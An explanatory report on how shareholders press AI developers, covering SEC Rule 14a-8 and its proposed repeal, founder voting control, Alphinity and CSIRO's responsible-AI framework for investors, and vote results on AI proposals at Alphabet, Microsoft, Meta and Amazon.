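# Alphinity's responsible-AI framework and investor pressure on AI developers

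## How shareholders can press a company on AI

Since about 2023, some investors have used the few powers they have as shareholders to press companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) to be more careful with it and more open about it. The Australian fund manager Alphinity worked with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, on a framework for judging how responsibly a company uses AI, and published it in April 2024. Shareholders of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have put requests about AI to a vote at annual meetings. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on their social and environmental conduct, has convened a coalition of investors on AI.

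Much of this activity grew out of ESG investing, in which investors weigh environmental, social and governance matters alongside a company's accounts. Some do this because they expect such matters to affect profits, since a polluter may face fines and a weak board may waste its owners' money. These investors focus on matters that are material, meaning important enough to affect an investment decision. Others want to invest according to their values. AI became an ESG concern after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and large companies began to build similar systems into their products. Data centres consume power and water, AI systems can discriminate or fabricate realistic video, and boards had to decide who would oversee them. Labour disputes also led to AI proposals. Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that advises investors how to vote, traces those at Netflix, Paramount and Warner Bros.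 Discovery in 2024 to the previous year's strikes by Hollywood actors and writers in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Since then nearly all such proposals have gone to technology companies.

### What an owner of shares can do

Stewardship is investors' term for using their influence as owners, and most of it happens in private. In an engagement, a fund manager's staff write to a company or meet its executives, ask for a change or a disclosure, and follow up some months later. The company has no duty to agree, but it has reasons to listen because large shareholders vote on its directors and executive pay. Outsiders rarely learn what either side said, so claims of success are hard to check.

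Shareholders can press a company publicly by voting at its annual meeting, where they elect directors, give an opinion on executive pay and decide on any proposals from other shareholders. Few attend. Most read the proxy statement that the company issues some weeks before, then authorise someone else, by proxy, to cast their votes. When savers hold shares through a fund, the fund manager normally votes for them. However, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that more than 900 funds let their investors direct the vote in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier.

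A shareholder unhappy with a board's handling of AI can also vote against the directors responsible, such as the chair of the committee that oversees risk. Directors care about this more than about most requests because they could lose their seats. But a vote against a director comes with no explanation, and an investor may dislike one policy but still think the director is good at the job. Revolts remain uncommon. Randall reports data from Broadridge, a company that processes shareholder votes, showing that support for directors stayed strong in 2026.

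Threatening to sell shares gives a shareholder limited leverage, because another investor would buy them and the company would lose no money. A sale affects the company only if enough investors avoid the company's shares to lower their price and make new capital more expensive. The seller also gives up its votes. An index fund cannot make this threat because it has to hold every company in its index.

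### One proposal, from filing to vote

In a shareholder proposal, a shareholder makes a written request to the company, and all shareholders vote on it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, has had a rule on such proposals since 1942. The current version, Rule 14a-8, requires a company to include a qualifying proposal in its proxy statement and on the ballot. Without the rule, a shareholder seeking votes might have to prepare and distribute separate voting papers at their own expense.

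The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, filed one of the proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot. The group asked the company to assess the risks that improper use of outside data in AI development poses to its business and the public. A shareholder needs a fairly small holding to file such a proposal. The SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020) set the minimum at $2,000 of shares held for three years, $15,000 held for two, or $25,000 held for one. Small holders cannot combine their shares to reach the minimum. Each filer may submit one proposal per meeting, with a limit of 500 words including the supporting argument.

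The company may then try to keep the proposal off the ballot on any of the thirteen grounds listed in Rule 14a-8. It can argue, for instance, that the request concerns ordinary business, which is left to management, or that it has already done most of what the filer wants. It can also exclude a repeat proposal if the subject recently won less than 5% of the vote on its first attempt, 15% on its second or 25% on a later one. The company must notify the SEC and the filer at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement. Alphabet's was dated 24 April 2026, so the deadline was 3 February.

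For decades, companies that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal usually requested a no-action letter, in which SEC staff said whether they would object. The staff considered the company's case and any reply from the filer, according to the SEC's *Informal Procedures Regarding Shareholder Proposals* (2019). The letters were never legally binding (Ballotpedia, 2026), but in practice they settled most disputes because neither side wanted to go to court.

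Filers withdraw many proposals before the vote. Typically the company offers part of what the filer asked for, such as a report or a new duty for a board committee, and the filer withdraws before the company prints its meeting papers. The company avoids a public vote that would show how many shareholders disagree with it. The filer gets something it might never have won in a vote, so a withdrawn proposal can achieve more than one that wins 20% support. But the terms often stay private, and some filers withdraw because they expect to lose.

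If the shareholders and the company don't reach a deal, the proposal goes into the proxy statement, where the board nearly always recommends voting against it. The data proposal at Alphabet won 12.3% of the vote. Randall puts average support for shareholder proposals across the market at 27.9% in 2026, up from 24.3% the year before.

Even a majority vote would not usually have bound Alphabet. State corporate law generally gives the board the power to manage the company, and a proposal that ordered the board to act could be excluded as improper under that law. Filers therefore phrase their proposals as requests, which lawyers call precatory proposals. But if a board ignores a majority vote, proxy advisers may recommend voting against its directors the following year.

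### Where founders hold the votes

At Meta and Alphabet, shareholders cannot win a majority vote without the founders' support. Both companies have dual-class shares, which give the founders ten votes per share and ordinary investors one. Glass Lewis puts the founders' voting power at the 2026 meetings at 60.8% for Meta and 52.9% for Alphabet, although they hold less than 20% of the economic value of each company. Microsoft and Amazon each have a single class of voting shares.

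Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet voted in 2026 on proposals to give every share one vote. Both proposals failed, but the published percentages don't show how shareholders other than the founders voted. Estimating their support requires assuming that the founders cast all their votes against the proposals and that every shareholder voted. Under these assumptions, all the support came from the other shareholders.

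| | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' share of the votes | 60.8% | 52.9% |
| Everyone else's share | 39.2% | 47.1% |
| Reported support for one share, one vote | 26.5% | 31.2% |
| Estimated support outside the founders' block | 26.5 / 39.2 = 68% | 31.2 / 47.1 = 66% |

Turnout is never complete, but lower turnout would strengthen the result. If only four-fifths of the outside votes at Meta were cast, about 78% of them would have been in favor. Glass Lewis likewise concludes that a majority of independent shareholders at both companies wanted the change. However, founder control does not explain every defeat, as the same calculation raises support for the data proposal at Alphabet from 12.3% to only about 26%.

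Large investors have opposed dual-class shares for years, with little success. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Defenders can point to returns. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4, though this may only be because founders of the most promising companies have the leverage to insist on dual-class shares.

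### The SEC steps back

On 17 November 2025 the staff of the SEC (2025) announced that they would stop answering most requests to exclude shareholder proposals during the season running to September 2026. They cited the large body of existing guidance and a backlog after a long government shutdown. A company that declared it had a reasonable basis for leaving a proposal out could still get a letter saying the staff would not object, but the staff would not check the declaration. They still reviewed claims that a proposal was improper under state law, because the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had recently questioned whether state law allows non-binding proposals. No company sought to exclude a proposal on that ground. In August 2026 the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) ended both that review and the letters until further notice.

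Atkins argued in July that the change had done little harm. He cited steady exclusion trends and only six lawsuits against companies that had excluded a proposal, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. The small number of lawsuits is weak evidence, because someone with a few thousand dollars of shares can seldom afford to sue. The change can also have a large effect at one company while the overall trend stays steady, as happened at Amazon.

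Then, on 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, mainly on legal grounds. In his *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026), Atkins argued that Congress never gave the SEC power to decide which matters shareholders may vote on, and that this power belongs to the state where a company is incorporated. Changing the ownership thresholds, he argued, would not fix that problem. He denied wanting to silence shareholders, who would instead rely on state law and, where states allow it, the company's governing documents. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) adds policy reasons, arguing that many of the original justifications have not held up, that the rule is now used to influence companies in ways its drafters did not intend, and that its existence has kept states from developing their own law.

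A companion change would give management more freedom to use the proxies it holds to vote on proposals that a shareholder brings to the meeting but the company leaves off its ballot. Shareholders could opt out of having their proxies used this way.

Investor groups object first that no existing process would replace the rule. Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors on sustainability, calls it the primary means of getting a written request onto the ballot. The shareholder advocate McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, warns that access would then depend on each state's law and on company bylaws, which a board can often rewrite without asking shareholders. Atkins expects states to compete for companies by writing sensible rules. Critics fear this competition because managers have a large say in where a company is incorporated, and Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*,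 report warnings of a "race to bottom". A 2025 Texas law already lets some companies there require a filer to hold at least $1 million of shares or 3% of the voting stock.

The dispute over costs is less conclusive. According to McRitchie, the SEC estimates savings of about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on any benefit. He cites research that associates the passing of a governance proposal with a 1.3% rise in the share price beyond what market movements would explain. That is a fair point against counting only costs, but it has little bearing on AI proposals, which hardly ever pass.

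The public comment period closed on 20 November. Rule 14a-8 was still in force at the start of December 2026, and McRitchie thought the commissioners might hold a final vote before the 2027 annual meeting season. Webb and Gambetta report that a lawsuit could pause the repeal.

### Which AI developers have public shareholders

Anyone can buy shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026 with extra votes for Elon Musk. OpenAI remains private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work still to do on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Garfinkle (2026) gives 2027 as the new window in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Until it lists, the public can press OpenAI only indirectly, for example through Microsoft, one of its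 large investors.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, listed in November 2026 and sold the public shares with very little voting power. Its October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of shares. The public buys Class A, with one vote per share. A single Class F share, held by a company the seven founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elect a majority of the board. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), counts four directors for the trust and three for the founders. Employees get Class E shares, with votes on a few limited matters. Class N has the same economic rights as Class A but almost no votes. Its holders include Amazon and Google, so investors cannot gain voting influence over Anthropic by pressing those two companies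 instead.

According to the prospectus, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Lichtenberg describes two exceptions. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as Class A, and the share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Even then, outside shareholders would help choose only the minority of directors the trust does not appoint. Shareholders could still file a proposal under Rule 14a-8 if the rule survives, but those who bought in the offering will not meet even the shortest holding period until November 2027.

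## Alphinity's framework for judging a company's use of AI

Alphinity is a Sydney fund manager that invests in Australian and global shares. It managed A$30 billion at the end of 2025 with 21 full-time staff, according to its *2025 Responsible Investment Report* (2026). A firm of that size cannot inspect the AI systems of every company it might invest in. Existing ESG checklists were little help because they covered related subjects such as data privacy but had no measures for AI itself. In early 2023 Alphinity agreed to develop such measures with Data61, the digital arm of CSIRO.

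Alphinity and CSIRO published the framework in *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024), with spreadsheet templates that anyone may download and adapt. They define responsible AI as developing and using AI so that it brings benefits while limiting harm.

### What 28 companies told the researchers

The project started in February 2023. The team interviewed 28 listed companies, including Microsoft, Shell, Accenture and several Australian banks, and studied the public documents of 25 more. About 60% of the interviewed companies were Australian. Of the companies invited, 34% declined, which implies about 14 refusals from 42 invitations. Some said their use of AI was not advanced enough, and others worried about giving away market-sensitive information. The companies that took part were therefore probably more advanced in their use of AI than most.

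Of the 28 companies in the sample, only about eleven (40%) had an internal policy on responsible AI and only about three (10%) had published one, while 62% had an AI strategy or were starting one. All 25 companies in the desk research had announced a recent AI initiative, but only 52% presented AI as a key opportunity in their recent annual reports.

Alphinity and CSIRO also say that only 19 of 200 companies in an outside assessment had announced AI principles, as evidence that the secrecy was widespread. They misread the assessment, the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023). It counted 52 of 200 technology companies with published principles in September 2023, which is 26%, not 9.5%. The 19 were the companies that had announced their first set in the past year. Most of the 200 still had not published any principles, so the broader point about secrecy holds.

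The interviews also showed that boards dealt with AI unevenly. Managers reported to them on it from time to time, whereas climate change or workplace safety could be a standing agenda item. About 42% of the companies had a director with strong technology skills, two directors with some, or a programme to improve the board's knowledge. Many companies had not considered the risks of AI they bought from suppliers. Privacy and cybersecurity worried the companies most, and none mentioned human rights as a concern. The team also repeatedly met companies that had a responsible-AI framework but little evidence of using it.

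### Rating the uses of AI

The framework has three steps, which an investor can take in order or separately. Step 1 is a quick screen of what a company does with AI. The template lists 27 uses of AI across nine sectors and comes with ratings already filled in. Each use has a rating on three factors:

- Regulatory risk follows the categories in the European Union's AI Act. Credit scoring and software that screens job applications are high risk, systems that interact with people are generally medium, and spam filters are low. The Act bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring by public authorities. Alphinity and CSIRO added a category for uses whose risk is still unclear.
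- Environmental and social impact covers nine topics, including greenhouse gas emissions, human rights, jobs and workplace safety.
- Scope distinguishes effects on one industry from effects that could spread through the economy.

Together, these factors determine whether a use has high, medium or low materiality. Alphinity and CSIRO demonstrate the method on an imaginary Australian consumer company. It uses AI to manage its supply chain, design its shop floors, control stock and run an internal chatbot, and it is considering AI for marketing and customer service. The investor finds these uses in the company's public documents and decides that two matter, tracing goods through the supply chain and dealing with customers. Both have medium regulatory risk and industry-wide scope. Supply chain tracing rates high for environmental and social impact and customer service rates medium, yet both are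 rated medium overall. The report gives no formula for combining the factors, so a reader cannot tell what would have raised supply chain tracing to high.

The impact rating covers benefits as well as harms, so a high rating does not necessarily mean danger. AI that helps a retailer find forced labour among its suppliers may rate as high as AI that watches the retailer's staff. This suits a fund manager who wants to identify profitable companies as well as risky ones. Jessica Cairns, who leads Alphinity's ESG work, called AI "a great opportunity for businesses" in Money Management's *AI presents greater threat than climate change* (2023) and said it was not an ESG risk by itself. But an investor who mainly wants to find harmful uses has to read the accompanying summary of impacts as well as the rating.

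### Ten points for governance

In Step 2 the investor checks how the company manages AI, using ten indicators worth one point each. The investor can assess some of them from public documents and should be able to assess the rest through a short conversation with the company's investor relations staff. The consumer company earns five points.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Consumer company |
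|---|---|---|
| 1. Board accountability | The board or a committee has explicit responsibility for responsible AI and receives a report at least once a year | Yes |
| 2. Board capability | At least one director has strong technology experience | Yes |
| 3. Public policy | The company publishes a responsible AI policy | No |
| 4. Sensitive uses | The policy requires extra oversight and approval for high-risk uses | Yes |
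| 5. Targets | The policy has clear targets, such as the share of staff trained | No |
| 6. Dedicated responsibility | A person or team oversees responsible AI | Yes |
| 7. Employee awareness | A programme teaches staff about AI and its ethical risks | No |
| 8. Integration | The policy is part of existing processes, such as risk management and procurement | Yes |
| 9. Incidents | The company tracks AI incidents and reports them internally | No |
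| 10. Metrics | The company publishes figures on responsible AI | No |

A score of 0 to 3 is weak, 4 to 7 moderate and 8 to 10 strong. The company gets the fourth point because its internal policy bans high-risk uses such as facial recognition for surveillance in shops, but not the third, because it has not published that policy.

### Questions for the company's AI staff

The moderate score, together with the risk to the company's reputation if its customer service AI goes wrong, persuades the investor to go on to Step 3. This is a much longer exercise and requires a conversation with the people who run the company's AI. It has 42 questions, arranged under the eight AI ethics principles that the Australian government endorsed in 2019:

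- human, social and environmental wellbeing
- human-centred values
- fairness
- privacy protection and security
- reliability and safety
- transparency and explainability
- contestability, meaning that people can challenge what an AI system does to them
- accountability.

One fairness question, for instance, is whether the company has safeguards against racial or gender bias in its data. A contestability question is whether outsiders affected by a system have a way to complain. The investor scores each answer from 0 to 5 and grades each principle as unacceptable, weak, acceptable or strong. The template also lists 43 metrics that a company could report, such as the number of cybersecurity incidents involving AI or the time it takes to resolve a complaint. Alphinity and CSIRO recommend the full set of questions only for companies that have high-risk uses and score poorly in Step 2. For other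 companies, the investor can choose the principles that matter most.

The investor assesses the consumer company in four areas. The company is weak on wellbeing because it has not assessed the environmental or social effects of its AI. It is also weak on privacy and security, where it has policies but little evidence of regular audits. Accountability is acceptable because staff have clear roles and the company has a system for managing AI risks, though there is no mention of keeping records that would let an auditor trace what an AI system did. The investor rates human-centred values "moderate", which is not one of the four grades. The company keeps a human involved in AI decisions, but its modern slavery statement does not cover AI.

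The investor ends up asking the company to publish a responsible AI policy, assess the social impact of AI in its supply chain and marketing, teach its staff about AI, and disclose more about its privacy audits and its compliance with privacy law. These requests are specific enough for an investor to raise in a meeting and check a year later. However, the investor doesn't ask the company to start tracking AI incidents, even though the company failed on this point in Step 2. Tracking incidents would be the most direct way for its managers to learn whether its systems were causing harm.

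### What the scores leave out

A company could earn all ten governance points without showing that its AI works safely, because the indicators cover policies, responsibilities, training and reports. A company that records 500 AI incidents in a year gets the same point as one that records five. Every indicator carries equal weight, so a staff training programme counts as much as an approval process for facial recognition. Almost any technology company will earn the point for having a director with technology experience.

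Step 3 comes closer to examining how systems behave, since it includes questions about bias, cyberattacks and outside evaluation. But the investor still depends largely on what the company's staff choose to reveal.

Alphinity and CSIRO started with policies and disclosure because companies published few figures on responsible AI, and an outsider cannot test a bank's lending model. A public policy at least gives investors a commitment they can hold the company to. Alphinity and CSIRO expected few companies to meet every requirement at first, and hoped that investors would use the framework to get better disclosure over time. When the framework came out, Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, said that investors needed to know where to look until companies routinely shared their policies and results.

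That is a fair argument for a bank or a retailer, provided useful figures eventually follow. But Alphinity's *One Year On* (May 2025) described disclosure of the main metrics as still at an early stage. Alphinity still wanted companies to report how many AI incidents and complaints they had, what their AI audits had found, and how much energy their AI used.

The argument is weaker for companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models. The 27 uses in Step 1 describe companies applying AI, and training a frontier model is not among them. An investor in Alphabet or Microsoft would therefore get a rating for, say, a customer service chatbot but none for developing the model behind it. Step 3 partly fills this gap with questions for developers as well as buyers of AI, including whether independent experts evaluate a company's foundation models, the large general models on which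 other products run. However, the suggested metric is the rate of these evaluations, so a company could report 100% without disclosing what the experts found.

### Whether a good ESG record predicts good AI management

Alphinity and CSIRO also argue that a company with good leadership on issues such as cybersecurity, diversity and employee engagement will probably handle AI thoughtfully too, and they call ESG ambitions "a proxy for good AI management". This would save fund managers work, because they already have ESG assessments of the companies they own.

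The support for this comes from the interviews, in which the team found that companies with good overall governance were more likely to weigh the benefits and risks of AI, while those with weak governance were unlikely to lead on responsible AI. The report gives examples such as Keysight, a technology company that lets staff try out AI tools in a closed environment, and the property group Mirvac, which compares risk and reward before adopting a new use. These examples are plausible, but the report does not compare companies' ESG ratings with their scores on the framework or with how often their AI went wrong. The 28 companies had also all agreed to talk about responsible AI, so the interviews provide little evidence about companies that would not.

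Some other findings suggest the opposite. Human rights are a standard ESG subject, yet none of the companies connected them with AI, including those praised for their ESG record. Some companies also did not seem to follow their own AI frameworks, so commitments on other ESG subjects may be no better a guide to what they do with AI.

Alphinity seems less sure elsewhere that strong ESG performance is a good sign of responsible AI. Its *A Responsible AI Framework for Investors* describes existing ESG frameworks as only a "handy stop-gap". But the claim has spread to Altiorem's *AI and ESG*, an introductory guide for ESG practitioners that draws on the framework. *AI and ESG* says that evidence suggests a link between strong ESG performance and responsible AI, but it relies on the same evidence as Alphinity.

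### Who has used it

People downloaded the report about 1,000 times and the toolkit about 100 times in the first week. Alphinity hoped the framework would become an industry standard, but there is little public sign that other fund managers use it to score companies. The developers planned to survey users, but no results have appeared.

Some companies have used the framework to assess their own practices. The health insurer Medibank, which suffered a major data breach in 2022, compared its practices with it, according to Alphinity. The Latin American online retailer MercadoLibre said the framework had been a helpful guide.

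Alphinity has used the framework mainly to prepare for meetings. In the year after publication it held 15 more engagements that drew on the framework, and it described its dealings with nine companies in some detail. It had encouraged seven of the nine to publish an AI policy, but only Commonwealth Bank of Australia had clearly done so. Alphinity says it gave the bank this advice in 2023 and that the policy came out later that year, but its *2024 ESG and Sustainability Report* (2025) dates the policy to 2024. Either way, the bank acted before the framework came out, because the April 2024 report already mentions the policy. The earlier conversations may have helped, but Alphinity acknowledges that it is one voice among many and sometimes cannot tell whether its engagement caused a change.

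By the end of 2025 Medibank had set up a working group that checks each use of AI for risks to customers, data and the company's reputation before it goes ahead. Alphinity counts this as progress on its main request, though Medibank was still considering whether to publish a policy. Alphinity had also twice suggested that the Spanish bank CaixaBank, which is investing €5 billion in AI, publish its internal policy. Progress on this modest request has been slow, but a working group that can stop a harmful project may matter more than a published policy.

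The most concrete change in Alphinity's accounts is at Nvidia, whose chips train and run many AI models. Nvidia set up an AI ethics committee in 2024, which recommended more testing and new safeguards for one product. The development and sales teams adopted the recommendations, which led to stricter checks on sales to certain customers. Alphinity learned of this in a meeting in early 2025 and does not claim to have prompted it.

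In 2025 Alphinity extended the framework to the supply chain behind AI. It met chip makers, cooling companies and cloud providers in South Korea, Taiwan and China, held 23 further engagements, and reviewed the climate plans of Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Google. Investors using the new version also look at water use in chip factories, conflict minerals, and data centres' strain on power grids. A new governance indicator covers whether a company applies its AI commitments to its suppliers. For cloud companies and AI developers, the additions cover models' energy use, data privacy and cybersecurity, but not tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Yet Alphinity says responsible AI matters most for AI developers and for companies with high-risk uses. Across all its holdings in 2025, it rated responsible AI as moderately material, partly because there was still little regulation.

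### How Alphinity has voted on AI

Alphinity votes against most shareholder proposals, supporting 19% of them in 2024 and 14% in 2025. It has split its votes on AI proposals, and its published reasons show how much weight it gives to disclosure.

In 2024, shareholders of both Alphabet and Microsoft voted on whether to request a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. Alphinity voted for the request at Alphabet because the company disclosed nothing on the subject. It voted against the request at Microsoft, explaining that it had interviewed the company for the CSIRO project in 2023, was comfortable with its governance, and regarded its new report on responsible AI as the first of its kind from a listed company. Microsoft had arguably earned some trust by being more open. But investors can't assess a particular risk from good general governance alone, and Alphinity accepted that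 governance in place of a report on misinformation.

In 2025 Alphinity supported a proposal at Amazon for stronger board oversight of the human rights risks of AI, a subject its interviewees had overlooked two years earlier. It opposed another proposal that asked Amazon to report on how data centres affected its climate commitments. Alphinity considered Amazon's existing disclosures excellent, and noted that fuel for transport and logistics produced over 90% of the company's operational emissions. That figure excludes emissions from suppliers, including those from making data centre chips. Alphinity extended its framework that year because such supply chain effects had become too large to ignore.

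## Shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

Shareholders filed proposals on AI before ChatGPT was released. In 2019 they asked Amazon to report on the human rights risks of its facial recognition software, and in 2022 they questioned Meta about targeted advertising and Alphabet about its algorithms. *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* (Cavé, Hearon and O’Brien, 2024) counted seven AI proposals in the United States in 2023, all at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and 16 in the first half of 2024. The filers were mostly trade union funds, religious investors, pension funds and firms that specialise in responsible investment. Nearly all of them wanted a published report, and none of their proposals won a majority.

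### Requests and votes in 2023 and 2024

The table lists the main proposals, with Apple for comparison. The official counts come from Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2023), Meta's *Form 8-K* (2024) and Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024), where the companies reported the voting results. Support means votes in favour as a share of votes for and against.

| Company | Meeting | Lead filer | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
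| Microsoft | 7 December 2023 | Arjuna Capital | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 21.2% |
| Apple | February 2024 | AFL-CIO | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Amazon | 22 May 2024 | AFL-CIO | Board committee on the human rights risks of AI | Under 10% |
| Meta | 29 May 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 16.7% |
| Meta | 29 May 2024 | Mercy Investment Services | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | 14.5% |
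| Alphabet | 7 June 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 17.6% |
| Alphabet | 7 June 2024 | SHARE | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | 18.6% |
| Alphabet | 7 June 2024 | Trillium Asset Management | Board oversight of AI | 7.4% |

The Amazon figure is inferred from Cavé and colleagues, who place that request below the proposals that won between 10% and 20% of the vote.

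SHARE, a Canadian group that represents investors, wanted outsiders to study how Alphabet's advertising systems affect people's rights and to publish the results. Advertising brought in about 80% of Alphabet's revenue, and the filers argued that automated targeting can worsen discrimination. According to PRI's *AI impact on Human Rights Assessment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, Google had already published a summary of such an assessment in 2019, for a tool that recognises celebrities' faces.

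Trillium wanted Alphabet to amend the charter of the board's audit committee to make it responsible for AI and for carrying out the company's AI principles. One supporter, the fund manager EdenTree, told PRI, a network of responsible investors, that the committee was already doing this work. The change would therefore have added little work, but other shareholders also had little reason to overrule the board. Cavé and colleagues think most investors find requests about board duties too prescriptive. Glass Lewis, for example, supported 17 of the 20 AI proposals that reached a vote in 2023 and 2024 but opposed the one for a new committee at Amazon.

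Apple's result was far higher. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, had asked a broad question about how the company used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. A similar request at Netflix won 43.3%. Neither Apple nor Microsoft is controlled by its founders, so a more likely reason for the gap between them is the advice their shareholders received. Glass Lewis backed the Apple request, but both it and its larger rival, ISS, opposed the Microsoft one because they thought Microsoft already disclosed enough.

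### The dispute over misinformation reports

Arjuna Capital, an investment firm that campaigns on social issues, led the requests for misinformation reports. Its partners at Meta and Alphabet were Open MIC, a non-profit that presses media and technology companies to be more accountable, and the campaign group Ekō. They wanted each company to publish an annual report on the risks to its business and to the public from its part in spreading false information made with generative AI. The report would also cover what the company planned to do about the harm and how it would measure whether its efforts worked. The company could leave out trade secrets.

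The financial argument started with legal liability. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. Arjuna warned that this protection might not cover false statements that a company's own AI produces, according to its press release in Silicon UK's *Microsoft Investors Weigh In on Generative Artificial Intelligence's Mis- and Disinformation Problem*. Julia Cedarholm of Arjuna added regulatory and reputational risks in ESG Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go “Beyond Platitudes”*, and said that widespread falsehoods could damage trust in the institutions the economy depends on. Investors who own shares in hundreds of companies would bear some of this wider harm even if Meta or Alphabet did not.

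The boards of Meta and Alphabet both replied that they were already dealing with the problem. Meta's board called the report "unnecessary" given the company's five pillars of responsible AI and its spending on safety (Goldman, 2024, *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings*). Alphabet pointed to its risk frameworks, testing of models before launch and public reporting.

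Shareholders had asked how well the companies' efforts worked, but these replies described only what the companies did. Ekō had evidence that the difference mattered. It reported that Meta had approved AI-generated election advertisements inciting violence, despite its promises about election content. The boards could fairly say that no agreed measure of AI misinformation existed and that a poor one would mislead, but they could have said so in a report and included whatever figures they used themselves.

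Meta's official result of 16.7% came from 838.8 million votes for the proposal and 4,175.4 million against. The company's ten-vote Class B shares, which belong mainly to Mark Zuckerberg, accounted for 3,448.1 million of the votes at the meeting. If all of these went against the proposal, the remaining shareholders cast 727.3 million votes against it:

838.8 / (838.8 + 727.3) = 53.6%

Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META* gives the same figure. Its later release, *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024), gives 56.3%, almost certainly because someone swapped two digits. Open MIC had not changed its method, because its figure of 84% for the "one share, one vote" proposal at the same meeting still matches this calculation.

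For Alphabet, Open MIC reports independent support of 45.7%. The official count was 2.2225 billion votes for and 10.3958 billion against, so Open MIC must have left out about 7.76 billion votes. Alphabet's founders, other directors and executives controlled close to that number in 2026, about 7.7 billion, while all Class B shares together carried 8.36 billion. Open MIC therefore probably removed only the insiders' votes. Removing all 8.36 billion would raise support to about 52%. Whether most outside shareholders at Alphabet wanted the report depends on whether one includes the few Class B holders who are not insiders.

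### Support since 2024

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The number of proposals grew over the same period and reached double digits for the first time in 2026.

The 2024 average looks too high. The five AI proposals at Alphabet and Meta in the table above averaged 15.0%, and Cavé and colleagues found that AI proposals received more than 20% support that year only at Apple, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery. Support has roughly halved from a 2024 baseline of about 15%.

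The best-supported AI proposal of 2026 at these three companies asked Amazon how it would meet its climate targets while building data centres for AI, and won 18.4% of the vote. A group of Amazon employees had led the same request in 2025, according to ICCR's *Amazon 2025 Shareholder Proposals* (2025). The least-supported proposal, which asked Amazon to set up an advisory council on AI with a focus on workers, won 0.001%.

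Part of the fall comes from such unpopular requests. TechGraph's *Alphabet shareholders reject all 13 proposals, re-elect entire board* reports that a 2025 proposal on discrimination by generative AI won 57 million votes, or 0.5%, with 12.41 billion against. In 2026 a request at Alphabet for a report on AI's water use won 1.5%. But unpopular new requests don't explain the whole fall, as a comparison of requests that shareholders voted on more than once shows.

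| Request | Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | 17.6% | no vote | 9.3% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | Alphabet | 7.4% | no vote | 3.7% |
| Report on data used in AI | Alphabet | no vote | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Report on data used in AI | Meta | no vote | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Report on data centres and climate targets | Amazon | no vote | 20.1% | 18.4% |

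The two proposals at Alphabet that date from 2024 lost about half their support. Support for those that shareholders first voted on in 2025 barely changed in 2026. So investors became less willing to back AI proposals after 2024, but the further drop in 2026 came largely from new, weaker proposals.

Whether a filer is conservative explains less about the vote than one might expect. The National Legal and Policy Center's request about AI data won the most support of any AI proposal at Alphabet in 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, puts that support at about 38% without the Class B votes. The rough estimate of 26% is lower because it removes only the founders' votes and assumes full turnout. The request was worded almost the same as Arjuna's, and investors seem to have judged it as a disclosure request, whatever they thought of the filer. They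 gave far less support to more openly political requests, such as one at Microsoft in 2025 about censorship by generative AI, which won 0.7%.

Better disclosure by the companies probably lost the filers some votes. Proxy advisers opposed the Microsoft proposal in 2023 because disclosure had improved, and Alphinity later did the same. Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited it the next year when opposing the request to add AI to the audit committee's charter. Shareholders who had wanted clearer oversight in 2024 could reasonably decide that they now had it. New disclosure less clearly answered the misinformation request, because in 2026 the board again relied mainly on its AI principles and governance.

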